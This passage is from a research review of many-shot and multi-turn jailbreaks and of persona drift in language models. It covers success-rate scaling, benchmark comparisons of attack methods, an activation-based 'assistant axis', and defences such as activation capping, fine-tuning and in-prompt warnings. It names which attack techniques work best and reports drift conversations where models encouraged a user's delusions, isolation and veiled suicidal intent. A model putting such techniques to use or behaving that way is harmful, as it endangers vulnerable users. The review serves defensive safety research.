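| 99 | almost exactly 100% | 99% |

In the second set, the average failure rate is 1/(N + 1), which for large N is a power law with an exponent of 1. The easy requests succeed early, and the remaining failures come increasingly from the hardest ones.

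The exponent depends on how the chances of success are spread across requests. After N tries, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a chance below about 1/N. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of requests near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent *b*, and that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* requires that density. When *b* is small, many requests are nearly impossible. With *b* = 0.3, making ten times as many tries only halves −log(success rate).

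Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports this explanation. It complied with every request within the allowed number of tries, so it had no group of nearly impossible requests, and its curve fell faster than a power law. Any finite set of requests that all have some chance of success must eventually show the same pattern, because the average failure rate comes to depend mostly on the hardest request, whose chance of still failing shrinks exponentially with more tries. That may be why *Escaping Alignment* found an exponent that kept rising with the number of attempts.

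A straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore not evidence that context is displacing the persona. Repetition alone leaves each request's chance of success the same on every try, but that chance rises with the amount of context if the context is displacing the persona. The two effects can combine. When Hughes and colleagues added a many-shot prompt to their altered requests, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

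### Multi-turn methods under equal conditions

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests. They first ran each method with its original judge and budget, capped at 50 exchanges. They then limited every method to ten exchanges, with three retries per turn and no fresh starts, and counted a success only when three different judges agreed.

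| Method | GPT-4o, own conditions | GPT-4o, equal conditions | GPT-5, own conditions | GPT-5, equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

The causes of the drop varied by method. On GPT-4o, the smaller budget alone cut ActorBreaker's success rate by 34 percentage points but Foot-in-the-Door's by only 7.5. The stricter judging cut Foot-in-the-Door's rate by 69 points even with the full budget. Crescendo's rate changed by no more than 5 points on any of the four models tested when the budget shrank, so its success doesn't depend on a large number of retries, though the equal conditions still allow some. On GPT-5, even the best method's success rate stayed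 far below 50%.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also swapped parts between methods and found that the way a method writes its messages matters most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest methods, write each message after seeing the model's latest reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. All five spread the attack over several turns, which suggests that adapting to the model matters more than moving gradually. But the methods' messages also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test Crescendo without its small steps.

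### Harmful answers by turn number

Measuring the share of harmful replies at each turn separately avoids part of the problem. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that this share rose as conversations went on. It would have stayed constant if turns were only independent tries at the same request. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. Depth counts messages from both sides, so the longest conversations, with a depth of 101, contain 51 replies.

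| Model and request | Harmful at 1st reply | At 6th reply | At 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, medical | 10% | 54% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 0% | 57% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 15% | 62% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% |

The half-dose is therefore at most 6 replies for the medical request and between 6 and 51 for the weapons request. These figures cover only two requests and depend on one classifier.

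Retries could still explain some of the rise. If conversations tend to stay harmful once they turn harmful, the share of harmful replies would grow even with a fixed chance of failure at each reply. But a fixed chance with no recovery doesn't fit GPT-OSS's results on the weapons request. Its share of safe replies fell from 100% to 55% over five further replies, and at that rate fewer than 1% would be safe by the 51st. In fact 38% were, so either some conversations recovered or some were much more resistant than others.

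Salmani and Lewis also checked whether the assistant's replies got worse because the simulated user became more aggressive. As the conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, while the replies continued to get worse. This is consistent with the accumulated history affecting the replies, although a mild message can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly. The experiment tests persistence more than gradual escalation, because the user pursued the harmful goal from the start.

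Results from shorter conversations are harder to interpret. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses a set of Japanese medical dialogues, reports median safety scores of about 9.5, 6.5 and 5.5 over the first three turns, but the questions changed from turn to turn and the later ones may have been harder to answer safely. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that also accept images, found that attacks succeeded less often when the harmful intent appeared early in the dialogue. Gradual escalation could explain this, but so could the greater amount of text that precedes a late request.

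Some multi-turn attacks rarely depend on their later turns. In *PsychJail* (2026), a persuasion program could take up to five turns, but the median success came on the first turn and the mean was between 1.20 and 1.37 turns, depending on the model. The program's training had rewarded early success. Most of the later turns came after the model had given in, so they reveal little about why it did.

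### The same request with and without a history

The cleanest test keeps the final request the same, allows one try, and changes only what comes before it. Russinovich and colleagues did this on Llama 2 70B with a short conversation leading up to a request for swearing. From the first word of the reply, they estimated that the final request had a 17.3% chance of success after one preparatory question and 99.9% after two. A more explicit wording succeeded less than 1% of the time after the same two questions, so the conversation had made the model likely to comply with one wording without making it likely to swear in general.

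They also built up the model's last preparatory reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance tended to rise with each added sentence, except where the reply noted that the word was controversial. It still rose when they left out the most influential sentence. These results come from a single conversation with a 2023 model.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) report 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion techniques raised average compliance with requests about making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. One technique, foot-in-the-door, placed a scripted act of compliance before the request. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that this technique raised the share of requests GPT-5 mini didn't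 refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. A single earlier concession can therefore have a large effect, without a long series of small steps.

An earlier turn can also make a model more cautious. Jordan asked nine models for mildly contentious opinions, such as which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. The request either opened the conversation, followed a harmless factual question on the same topic, or followed a more extreme version that the model usually refused.

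| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the more extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The more extreme request raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of how far a conversation has shifted a model, because a single turn can raise or lower compliance. These requests were far milder than those in the attack studies. The increase in compliance on Opus 5 also did not carry over to refused requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions.

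*MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts with multi-turn dialogues for the same harmful goals and found the dialogues more successful. Each got only one attempt, so retries can't explain the difference. But another program wrote the single prompts, so part of the gap may reflect how good that program was.

The sentence-by-sentence test on Llama 2 70B was the only one of these comparisons that changed the model's own words and nothing else. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) made similar changes for ordinary tasks, in which models often do worse when the instructions arrive over several turns. The experimenters replayed the same user messages but altered one of the model's earlier replies at a time. At least one such change improved the result in 63.7% of the selected conversations that had gone badly, although most of the replies they tested made no difference. Some of the improvements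 may be due to chance, because the experimenters tested several replies in each conversation. If escalation works in the same way, a few of the model's replies may account for most of the effect.

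## Drift in ordinary long conversations

Persona drift is unintended movement away from the assistant persona. It can happen while a user edits an essay or talks about a bad week, whereas in gradual escalation the user is working towards something the model would refuse. Harmful-response rates can miss drift because the user may never ask for anything harmful. Lu and colleagues therefore measured it inside the model, as a position on a line they call the assistant axis, which runs from the default assistant to other characters.

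### Building the assistant axis

They built a separate axis for each of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as lawyer, jester and ghost, and produced five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each system prompt, or 1,200 answers per role. Different characters would answer these questions differently. One asks about people who take credit for others' work.
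3. A judge model marked whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.
4. For each role with at least ten fully played or ten partly played answers, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of those answers. They treated full and partial role-play separately, so one role could give two vectors. Depending on the model, this produced 377 to 463 vectors. The researchers made another vector from 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself.
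5. They subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the default assistant's vector. The difference is the assistant axis.

The researchers place a new reply on the axis by averaging its activations in the same way and projecting the result onto the axis. A high value means the model is close to its default persona.

This subtraction would produce an axis for any model, so the axis needs independent support. Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using the default assistant. It closely matched the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would be a perfect match). The default assistant lies almost at one end of that direction, near roles such as consultant and reviewer, but it lies well inside the range on the nine directions along which the roles differ next most. The axis also affects behaviour,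 since pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to give themselves a new name and life story.

The axis still captures only part of what happens in a conversation. Together, all the directions that separate the roles account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

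The assistant end seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers steered two base models towards it, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Yet therapy-like conversations were among those that moved a chat model furthest from its default persona.

### Which conversations move the model

The drift experiment covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind of conversation, Lu and colleagues wrote five fictional users, and Kimi K2 proposed 20 topics per user, which made 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They ran the full set with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each playing the user. The model being tested had no system prompt.

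All three models stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding conversations and mostly did in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved every model away from the assistant persona, whichever model played the user. Philosophy moved Llama further than therapy did.

Lu and colleagues show these movements in graphs and don't report an average change per turn. The raw positions can't be compared between models because they depend on the size of each model's activations. The researchers also don't define a position at which the persona counts as displaced, so the experiment doesn't provide a half-dose in turns. The later parts of the curves are less certain because each average includes only the conversations that lasted that long, sometimes as few as ten.

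The instructions to the simulated users gave their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, which could have made the drift larger than it would be with real users. The instructions can't explain why therapy and philosophy conversations had more effect than coding ones, because they were the same for all four kinds of conversation.

### Are turns a dose?

Fifteen turns of coding help did not displace the persona, so the number of turns alone can't explain the drift. To find out what does, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

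The latest message predicts the model's position better than it predicts the change in position, which is the opposite of what one would expect if each message pushed the model a certain distance and the pushes added up. The low figure for the change is about what one would expect if earlier turns had no effect of their own. For example, if the latest message explained 65% of the variance in position, the rest were random, and the effects of neighbouring messages had a correlation of 0.5, the latest message would explain about 12% of the variance in the change.

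Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models in their assistant persona. The models drifted from it when messages pressed them to reflect on their own workings or describe their experiences, asked for a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. In this experiment, then, the number of turns mattered mainly because a conversation takes some time to reach such messages.

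This conclusion doesn't fully follow, as Lu and colleagues partly acknowledge, because each user message depends on the conversation before it. Keeping the final message fixed, as Russinovich and colleagues did, would remove this dependence.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* varied the number of turns, though for an assigned persona called Paul. The agent software had kept the conversation history but sent Paul's description only at the start of a session. The study reproduced this fault on Claude Opus 4.5 with 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated check-ins before a person wrote to the agent, running 10 sessions for each number. The agent failed in 10, 10, 7 and 10 sessions respectively, for example by treating Paul as someone else. It never failed in 20 sessions that included the description on every turn.

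The kind of turn mattered far more than the number of turns. One automated turn weakened the persona as much as fifteen did. When a conversation with a person about Paul's life and interests replaced the check-ins, the agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions, even without the description.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Old Habits Die Hard* that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. They gave models sequences of related questions and recorded whether a behaviour in one answer recurred in the next. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused again 90% of the time after a refusal and answered again 67% of the time after an answer. These two probabilities add up to 1.57, whereas they would add up to 1 if each answer were independent of the last. The sums were lower for sycophancy (1.14 and 1.33 in two tests) and for factual errors (1.12 and 1.13).

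The carryover weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions, which they attribute to the loss of a coherent topic. But arranging questions by similarity also groups together those that a model would refuse anyway, and shuffling breaks up these groups, so the comparison can't separate the effect of history from the similarity of the questions. Even if the carryover does come from history, it fades quickly. In the researchers' two-state model, the influence of a refusal shrinks to 57% of its previous size with each turn, and to about 6% after five turns.

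*Drift No More?* (2025) also found no steady growth with turns. It measured how far a model diverged from a reference model and found that the divergence fluctuated around a limited level. It describes the process as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η − δ

where D is the divergence, g its systematic change, η a random disturbance and δ the effect of reminders. For example, if each turn adds 1 unit and removes a fifth of the existing divergence, D climbs towards 5 and stays there. Early turns then act like a dose, while later ones add almost nothing. A different g would let D grow without limit, so the evidence for a plateau is the measurements, not the equation.

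### Position on the axis and harmful answers

To test whether distance from the assistant leads to harmful replies, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The first reply's position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in the harmful-response rate.

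The character the model plays matters, as well as how far that character is from the assistant. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Since the harmful questions were the same after every opening, the experiment shows that earlier context can influence a later answer, at least when that context includes an instruction to play a role.

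The evidence of harm from drift without such an instruction consists of three conversations. In the first, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned their family's concern. In the second, Qwen supported a user's withdrawal from other people. In the third, Llama endorsed a distressed user's veiled expression of suicidal intent. In each case the model's position had fallen as the conversation went on. The researchers designed these conversations to look for bad behaviour, so the results show that such harm can happen but not how often.

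### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent displacement with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects the activations, *h*, only when they fall below it:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along that axis, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant direction. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. Ordinary steering, which shifts the many-shot curve, adds the same amount regardless of the position.

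The researchers tested the method with persona-modulation prompts, which had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the personas. On Qwen and Llama, the best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. That would lower rates in the original range to roughly 26% to 35%, still far above the rate without a persona.

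The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some. But the researchers chose the settings by comparing many combinations of layers and minimum positions on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat inflated. None of the four tests measures role-play that a user legitimately wants. In one replayed conversation, the capped Qwen still took on the character it was given, but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

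Capping also helped in the three drift conversations. Qwen responded more cautiously to the user's theories, and both models encouraged isolated users to contact other people. The researchers replayed the original user messages, so the simulated users couldn't react to the better replies. A real conversation might have changed course earlier.

### Models talking to each other

Two models in conversation can drift from their instructions without any human involvement. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations,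 the model followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on, and began to follow its partner's.

They propose that drift occurs because the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. In a smaller LLaMA 2 model, the share of attention on the prompt stayed nearly constant within a reply but dropped sharply between turns. Artificially raising this share in the 70B model reduced the drift but somewhat lowered general knowledge scores.

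This explanation fits drift from an assigned instruction, but it can't account for the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because their models had no system prompt. The two studies measure departures from different things, an assigned instruction in one and the trained persona in the other, though they are often cited together as evidence of persona drift.

Ko and Geiping describe a more dramatic case from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the exchange moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse, symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies. These conversations also lack the ordinary tasks that keep a model in its assistant persona, and they start with the kind of subject that caused drift in all three models in Lu and colleagues'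 experiment.

Conversations between copies of a model don't always become steadily more extreme. When the models in Ko and Geiping's debates discussed a topic without assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support for the proposition.

They also measured how far each model moved when paired with a different one. On their scale, 0 means a model ends where it does when debating itself, and 1 means it ends level with its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. But the scale has a built-in bias. The model's movement and the line towards its partner are both measured from the model's own endpoint, so random error in that endpoint affects both and would push the average above 0 even if partners had no influence.

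A separate measure suggests some of the influence is real. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners made more such comments with it than when debating themselves. Ko and Geiping did not test whether this change in conversational style involves any departure from the assistant persona.

### Whether a displaced model returns

There is little direct evidence on whether a model returns to its assistant persona when a conversation goes back to ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues report one case, in which a prompt had made Qwen play an information broker involved in insider trading and moved it far from the assistant on the axis. Qwen moved further away when the user asked about the character's background and back toward the assistant when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough of these explanations, it was back in the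 assistant's range and refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, having complied consistently until then.

Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the assistant persona is a basin of attraction. The recovery also fits their simpler finding that a model's position follows the latest message, since practical questions keep models near the assistant end in any conversation. Even if the model's position looks normal, it has not fully recovered, because it still complies half the time, compared with a usual rate below 5% without a persona.

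Experiments with assigned personas provide indirect evidence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. They added separate test questions at ten points in each conversation. The personas faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character, and differences in token count did not explain this. As the personas faded, the models also refused more unsafe requests, approaching the rate of the same models without a persona. Ordinary tasks seem to move a model back toward its default behavior even while the persona instruction remains in its context.

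Experiments with an agent called Paul show how hard it can be to tell which persona is present. When a person contradicted an agent that had lost the Paul persona, it returned to normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. In a follow-up, the experimenters asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered who was speaking. Only one still spoke as Paul, and the others mostly called themselves Claude. In five other conversations, the experimenters removed Paul's description and then put it back, and the Paul persona returned every time. In this case the default persona was the stable one, and conversation alone rarely displaced it.

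A model may be slower to recover from pressure that leaves many explicit claims in the transcript. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested this with facts instead of personas. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, then withdrew the claim or told the model to ignore it. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two question sets (14 combinations) and counted a recovery only if the answers met five criteria for matching those from a clean conversation.

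| What happened after the pressure | Full recoveries, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| A retraction, a new system instruction or a request to check the answer, with the history kept | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the history | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaced the history | 12 |
| Removal of all the turns that contained pressure | 14 |

Neutral conversations of similar length did not have the same effect, so the wrong claims mattered more than the amount of text. Removing some of the wrong claims helped, but in the five combinations where Shnaidman tested this, the models returned to normal only after every turn containing one was removed. Adding trustworthy evidence while keeping the history raised accuracy from 37% to 93%. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a false belief about a fact may not behave like a displaced persona. No comparable experiment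 has varied the number of ordinary turns to find how many are needed to restore the assistant persona.

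## What safety training and warnings change in the curve

Safety training can make displaced behaviour less likely at the start, which raises the intercept of the curve. It can also make the model learn less from each added example, which lowers the exponent. A higher intercept only means that displacement takes more examples, but if the exponent were zero, added examples would have no effect.

### What a higher intercept is worth

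If the floor K is zero, the power law gives a half-dose of (C/ln 2)^(1/α), so doubling C multiplies the half-dose by 2^(1/α).

| Exponent α | Half-dose with C = 5 | Half-dose with C = 10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 shots | 14 shots | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 52 shots | 208 shots | 4 times |
| 0.25 | about 2,700 shots | about 43,000 shots | 16 times |

Doubling C therefore raises the half-dose much more in a model that learns slowly from examples. Halving the exponent from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it even more, multiplying it by 52 when C is 5.

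Attackers can also give larger doses as context windows grow. A window of a million tokens holds 250 times as many examples as one of 4,000. To raise the half-dose by the same factor, training would have to multiply C by 250 if α is 1, 16 if α is 0.5, and 4 if α is 0.25. Anil and colleagues add that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot prompting with another method. If α is 0.5, a method that halves C would cut the half-dose to a quarter.

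Training that only lowers the starting probability looks less valuable under the Bayesian law, where it adds a fixed number of examples to the half-dose instead of multiplying it. For instance, if each example multiplies the odds of the new character by 4, an attacker needs only five more examples to offset a thousandfold cut in the starting odds.

### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used insulting replies for both kinds of training, and deceptive ones for reinforcement learning as well. As training went on, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the unwanted replies rose, but it kept falling at least as fast with each added example. The intercept had risen and the exponent had not dropped. (One caption in the paper says that the intercept decreased, which contradicts the main text.)

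Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's output on its most likely wordings, which would raise the NLL of most unusual replies, whether harmful or not. This effect explains little of the rise. It resembles lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, so the researchers recalculated Claude 2.0's NLLs for insults at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the curve only slightly compared with how far reinforcement learning had raised it.

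### Training on many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues then trained models on the attack itself. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 examples, and the final answer was always harmless. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which made eight combinations. They fine-tuned on up to about a billion tokens and tested on prompts with up to 30 examples.

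The intercept rose again, and the exponent barely changed. Harmful replies became less likely at every number of examples, but each added example still made them more likely. When the examples were harmless, however, the slope went to zero. The researchers think the model had already learned what harmless replies look like and gained nothing from more examples.

Reinforcement learning gave the same result for harmful replies. The researchers took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in its training with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples. A preference model, which scores replies, penalised the harmful ones. Varying the share of these prompts, up to half of the total, made no qualitative difference.

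The rise in the intercept may overstate how much safer the model became. Reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of harmless replies, probably because the model's wording had moved away from that of the prewritten test replies. The same change could have raised the NLL of the harmful replies.

A higher C is also hard to tell from a higher floor in the plots, because the NLLs of harmful replies range only from about 250 to 330. Suppose a curve falls from 280 at one example to 250 at 30, and training raises its starting point to 310. The NLL at 30 examples would be 277 if training multiplied the whole curve by a constant, and 280 if it added a constant. This difference of about 1% matters because a higher floor would limit the behaviour permanently, while a higher C would only delay it. Anil and colleagues saw no significant shift in the floor, but a shift this small would be easy to miss.

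### A study that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, or at most 33 million tokens given their 8,192-token window. The attack prompts contained 8 to 49 answers to dangerous questions or 8 to 65 insults, always followed by an appropriate final reply. Half used the model's standard role markers, and the other half put the invented dialogue inside the user's message with made-up markers. They also included ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

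They tested the model on held-out insults and on three sets of dangerous questions. Only one of the three sets (set A here) came from the same source as the training data. The slopes below give the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token for each doubling of the number of examples. A slope of zero means added examples have no effect, and a positive slope means they make the unwanted reply less likely.

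| Test set | Before training, made-up markers | After training, made-up markers | After training, standard markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions A | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Dangerous questions B | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Dangerous questions C | −0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

With standard markers, the untrained model's slope was the same on insults and steeper on the dangerous questions. Training removed the downward slope on three of the four sets but, oddly, not on set A, the dangerous questions most like the training data.

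The model's answers also improved. Two language-model judges rated 100 answers per set at the largest number of examples, using standard markers. These are the averages of their ratings:

| Test set | Examples | Inappropriate answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions A | 48 | 45% | 2% |
| Dangerous questions B | 48 | 29% | 1% |
| Dangerous questions C | 28 | 21.5% | 4% |
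| Insults | 48 | 96.5% | 1.5% |

Before training, the model's half-dose fell within the tested range only for insults. For the dangerous questions, it must be higher than the largest number of examples in the table, unless the rate peaked with fewer examples.

Anil and colleagues warned that training a model not to learn bad behaviour from examples might weaken its general ability to learn from them. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a task the model could work out only from examples, converting strings of ones and zeros into "odd" and "even". The trained model did as well as the original. This is encouraging, but the training data included similar number-sequence puzzles, so a less familiar task would have been a harder test.

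The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it still refused the toxic ones. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.85 before training, a difference within the margin of error. The main drawback was its style. In side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20%.

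Other training against attacks has had worse side effects. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested MUSE, a method that trains a model on multi-turn safety data, on the same Llama model. MUSE cut the success rate of many-shot prompts from 63.5% to 25.0%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test.

### Why the two studies differ

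Only Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope, even though Anil and colleagues trained on far more text, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up role markers in their training data and report that the model did not generalise beyond its training set without them. The model may have learned from the markers to distinguish its own replies from a dialogue pasted into the prompt.

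A further experiment fits this idea. The researchers also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies, to sharpen the distinction between that assistant and the real one. The slopes became much flatter, but the researchers abandoned the method because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

The studies also differed in prompt length. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts about as long as the longest ones they tested, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. The flat slopes on Llama may therefore hold only for prompts about as long as those used in training. Training with made-up markers on up to 10 examples and then testing on 30 would help separate the two explanations.

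Ackerman and Panickssery estimate from the remaining slope on set A that their trained model would start to give harmful answers at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They did not test this because they took the model's window to be 8,192 tokens, but the model can read more than that, as Kim and colleagues showed with much longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery's results also come from one small model, which Meta had already trained against many-shot attacks, and may not carry over to a larger one.

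### What instruction tuning changes

Under the Bayesian law, training could lower the prior probability of an unwanted character, or it could damage the model's knowledge of how that character behaves. If it only lowers the prior, enough examples should bring the character back.

Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on text from five random generators, then fine-tuned each model on just one of them. They tested whether examples in the prompt could bring back the other four. The amount of fine-tuning data ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the original training set. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the models' priors, though larger models needed more before their priors shifted. With more fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting text from the other generators, even after many examples. Supervised training can therefore damage abilities that examples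 would otherwise recover, at least in small models and at a scale comparable to pretraining.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. It changed the model's knowledge more than supervised tuning did, but it also made text from the preferred generator less likely. This can happen because the method rewards a larger gap between the probabilities of the two texts, and that gap can widen even while both probabilities fall. All four laws fitted the curves less well after heavy preference training, so the priors they give are less reliable there.

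Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior for harmful compliance and for three malevolent personality traits. But as examples accumulated, the fitted probability of the unwanted behaviour still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. They conclude that tuning left the model able to learn the behaviour from examples, possibly because tuning uses so much less computation than pretraining.

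The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for the personality traits than for dangerous requests, which the laws fitted poorly. The conclusion may still be compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmful examples had less effect on the tuned model, because a model with a much lower prior would also give fewer harmful answers after a moderate number of examples.

### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

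A developer can also change the curve without training, by adding text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two such additions on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and 8 to 205 examples of bad behaviour. One was a warning before the examples that the coming question might be a trick, with a short reminder after the final question. The other was 20 harmful questions with refusals, placed at the start.

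| Addition to a 205-shot prompt | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals at the start | 54% |
| Warnings before and after | 2% |

The warnings kept the rate low at every length, so the half-dose with warnings is above 205 shots. The refusals made only a small difference. (The main text says these rates are for deception, but the appendix says the questions came from all the categories. An undefended rate of 61% fits the appendix better, because the main experiment found 73% for deception and 59% on average.)

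Anil and colleagues reported the 2% figure without measuring how often the warnings made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests. They also did not test the two warnings separately. The one after the question may have produced most of the effect, since it is the last text before the model's answer.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of a refusal example depends heavily on its position in the prompt. They added one harmful question, answered with a refusal, to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rate was 63.5% without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end, after the attacker's question. Ten refusals elsewhere in the prompt lowered the rate only to 55.0%, much like the 20 refusals on Claude 2.0.

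With the refusal at the end, the rate on Llama stayed at or below about 4% as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and long documents fell only slightly.

Chen and colleagues say that their main results are for 32 examples, but some of the figures match rates they report elsewhere for longer prompts. Llama's 63.5% was its highest rate, reached at 64 examples, and Qwen 2.5 7B only reached its 39.5% at 256. The main results may therefore be each model's highest rate, which would make the undefended models look less resistant at 32 examples than they were.

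Their explanation for the method also has problems. They argue that harmful examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning, and that the refusal pushes the model's representation of the attacker's question back to where it was. But in a chat model of this type, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so text added after the question can change only what follows, not the representation of the question itself. Their formula also adds up the examples' effects without regard to order, so it doesn't predict that moving the refusal from the start to the end would cut the success rate from 58.0% to 4.2%.

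A simpler explanation is that the model gives more weight to the most recent example, which here is a refusal. This would also explain why the same addition cut the success rate of two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, to 0.0% on all four main models. But the model does not copy the refusal every time, or it would have failed the tests of ordinary tasks.

### Evidence on newer models

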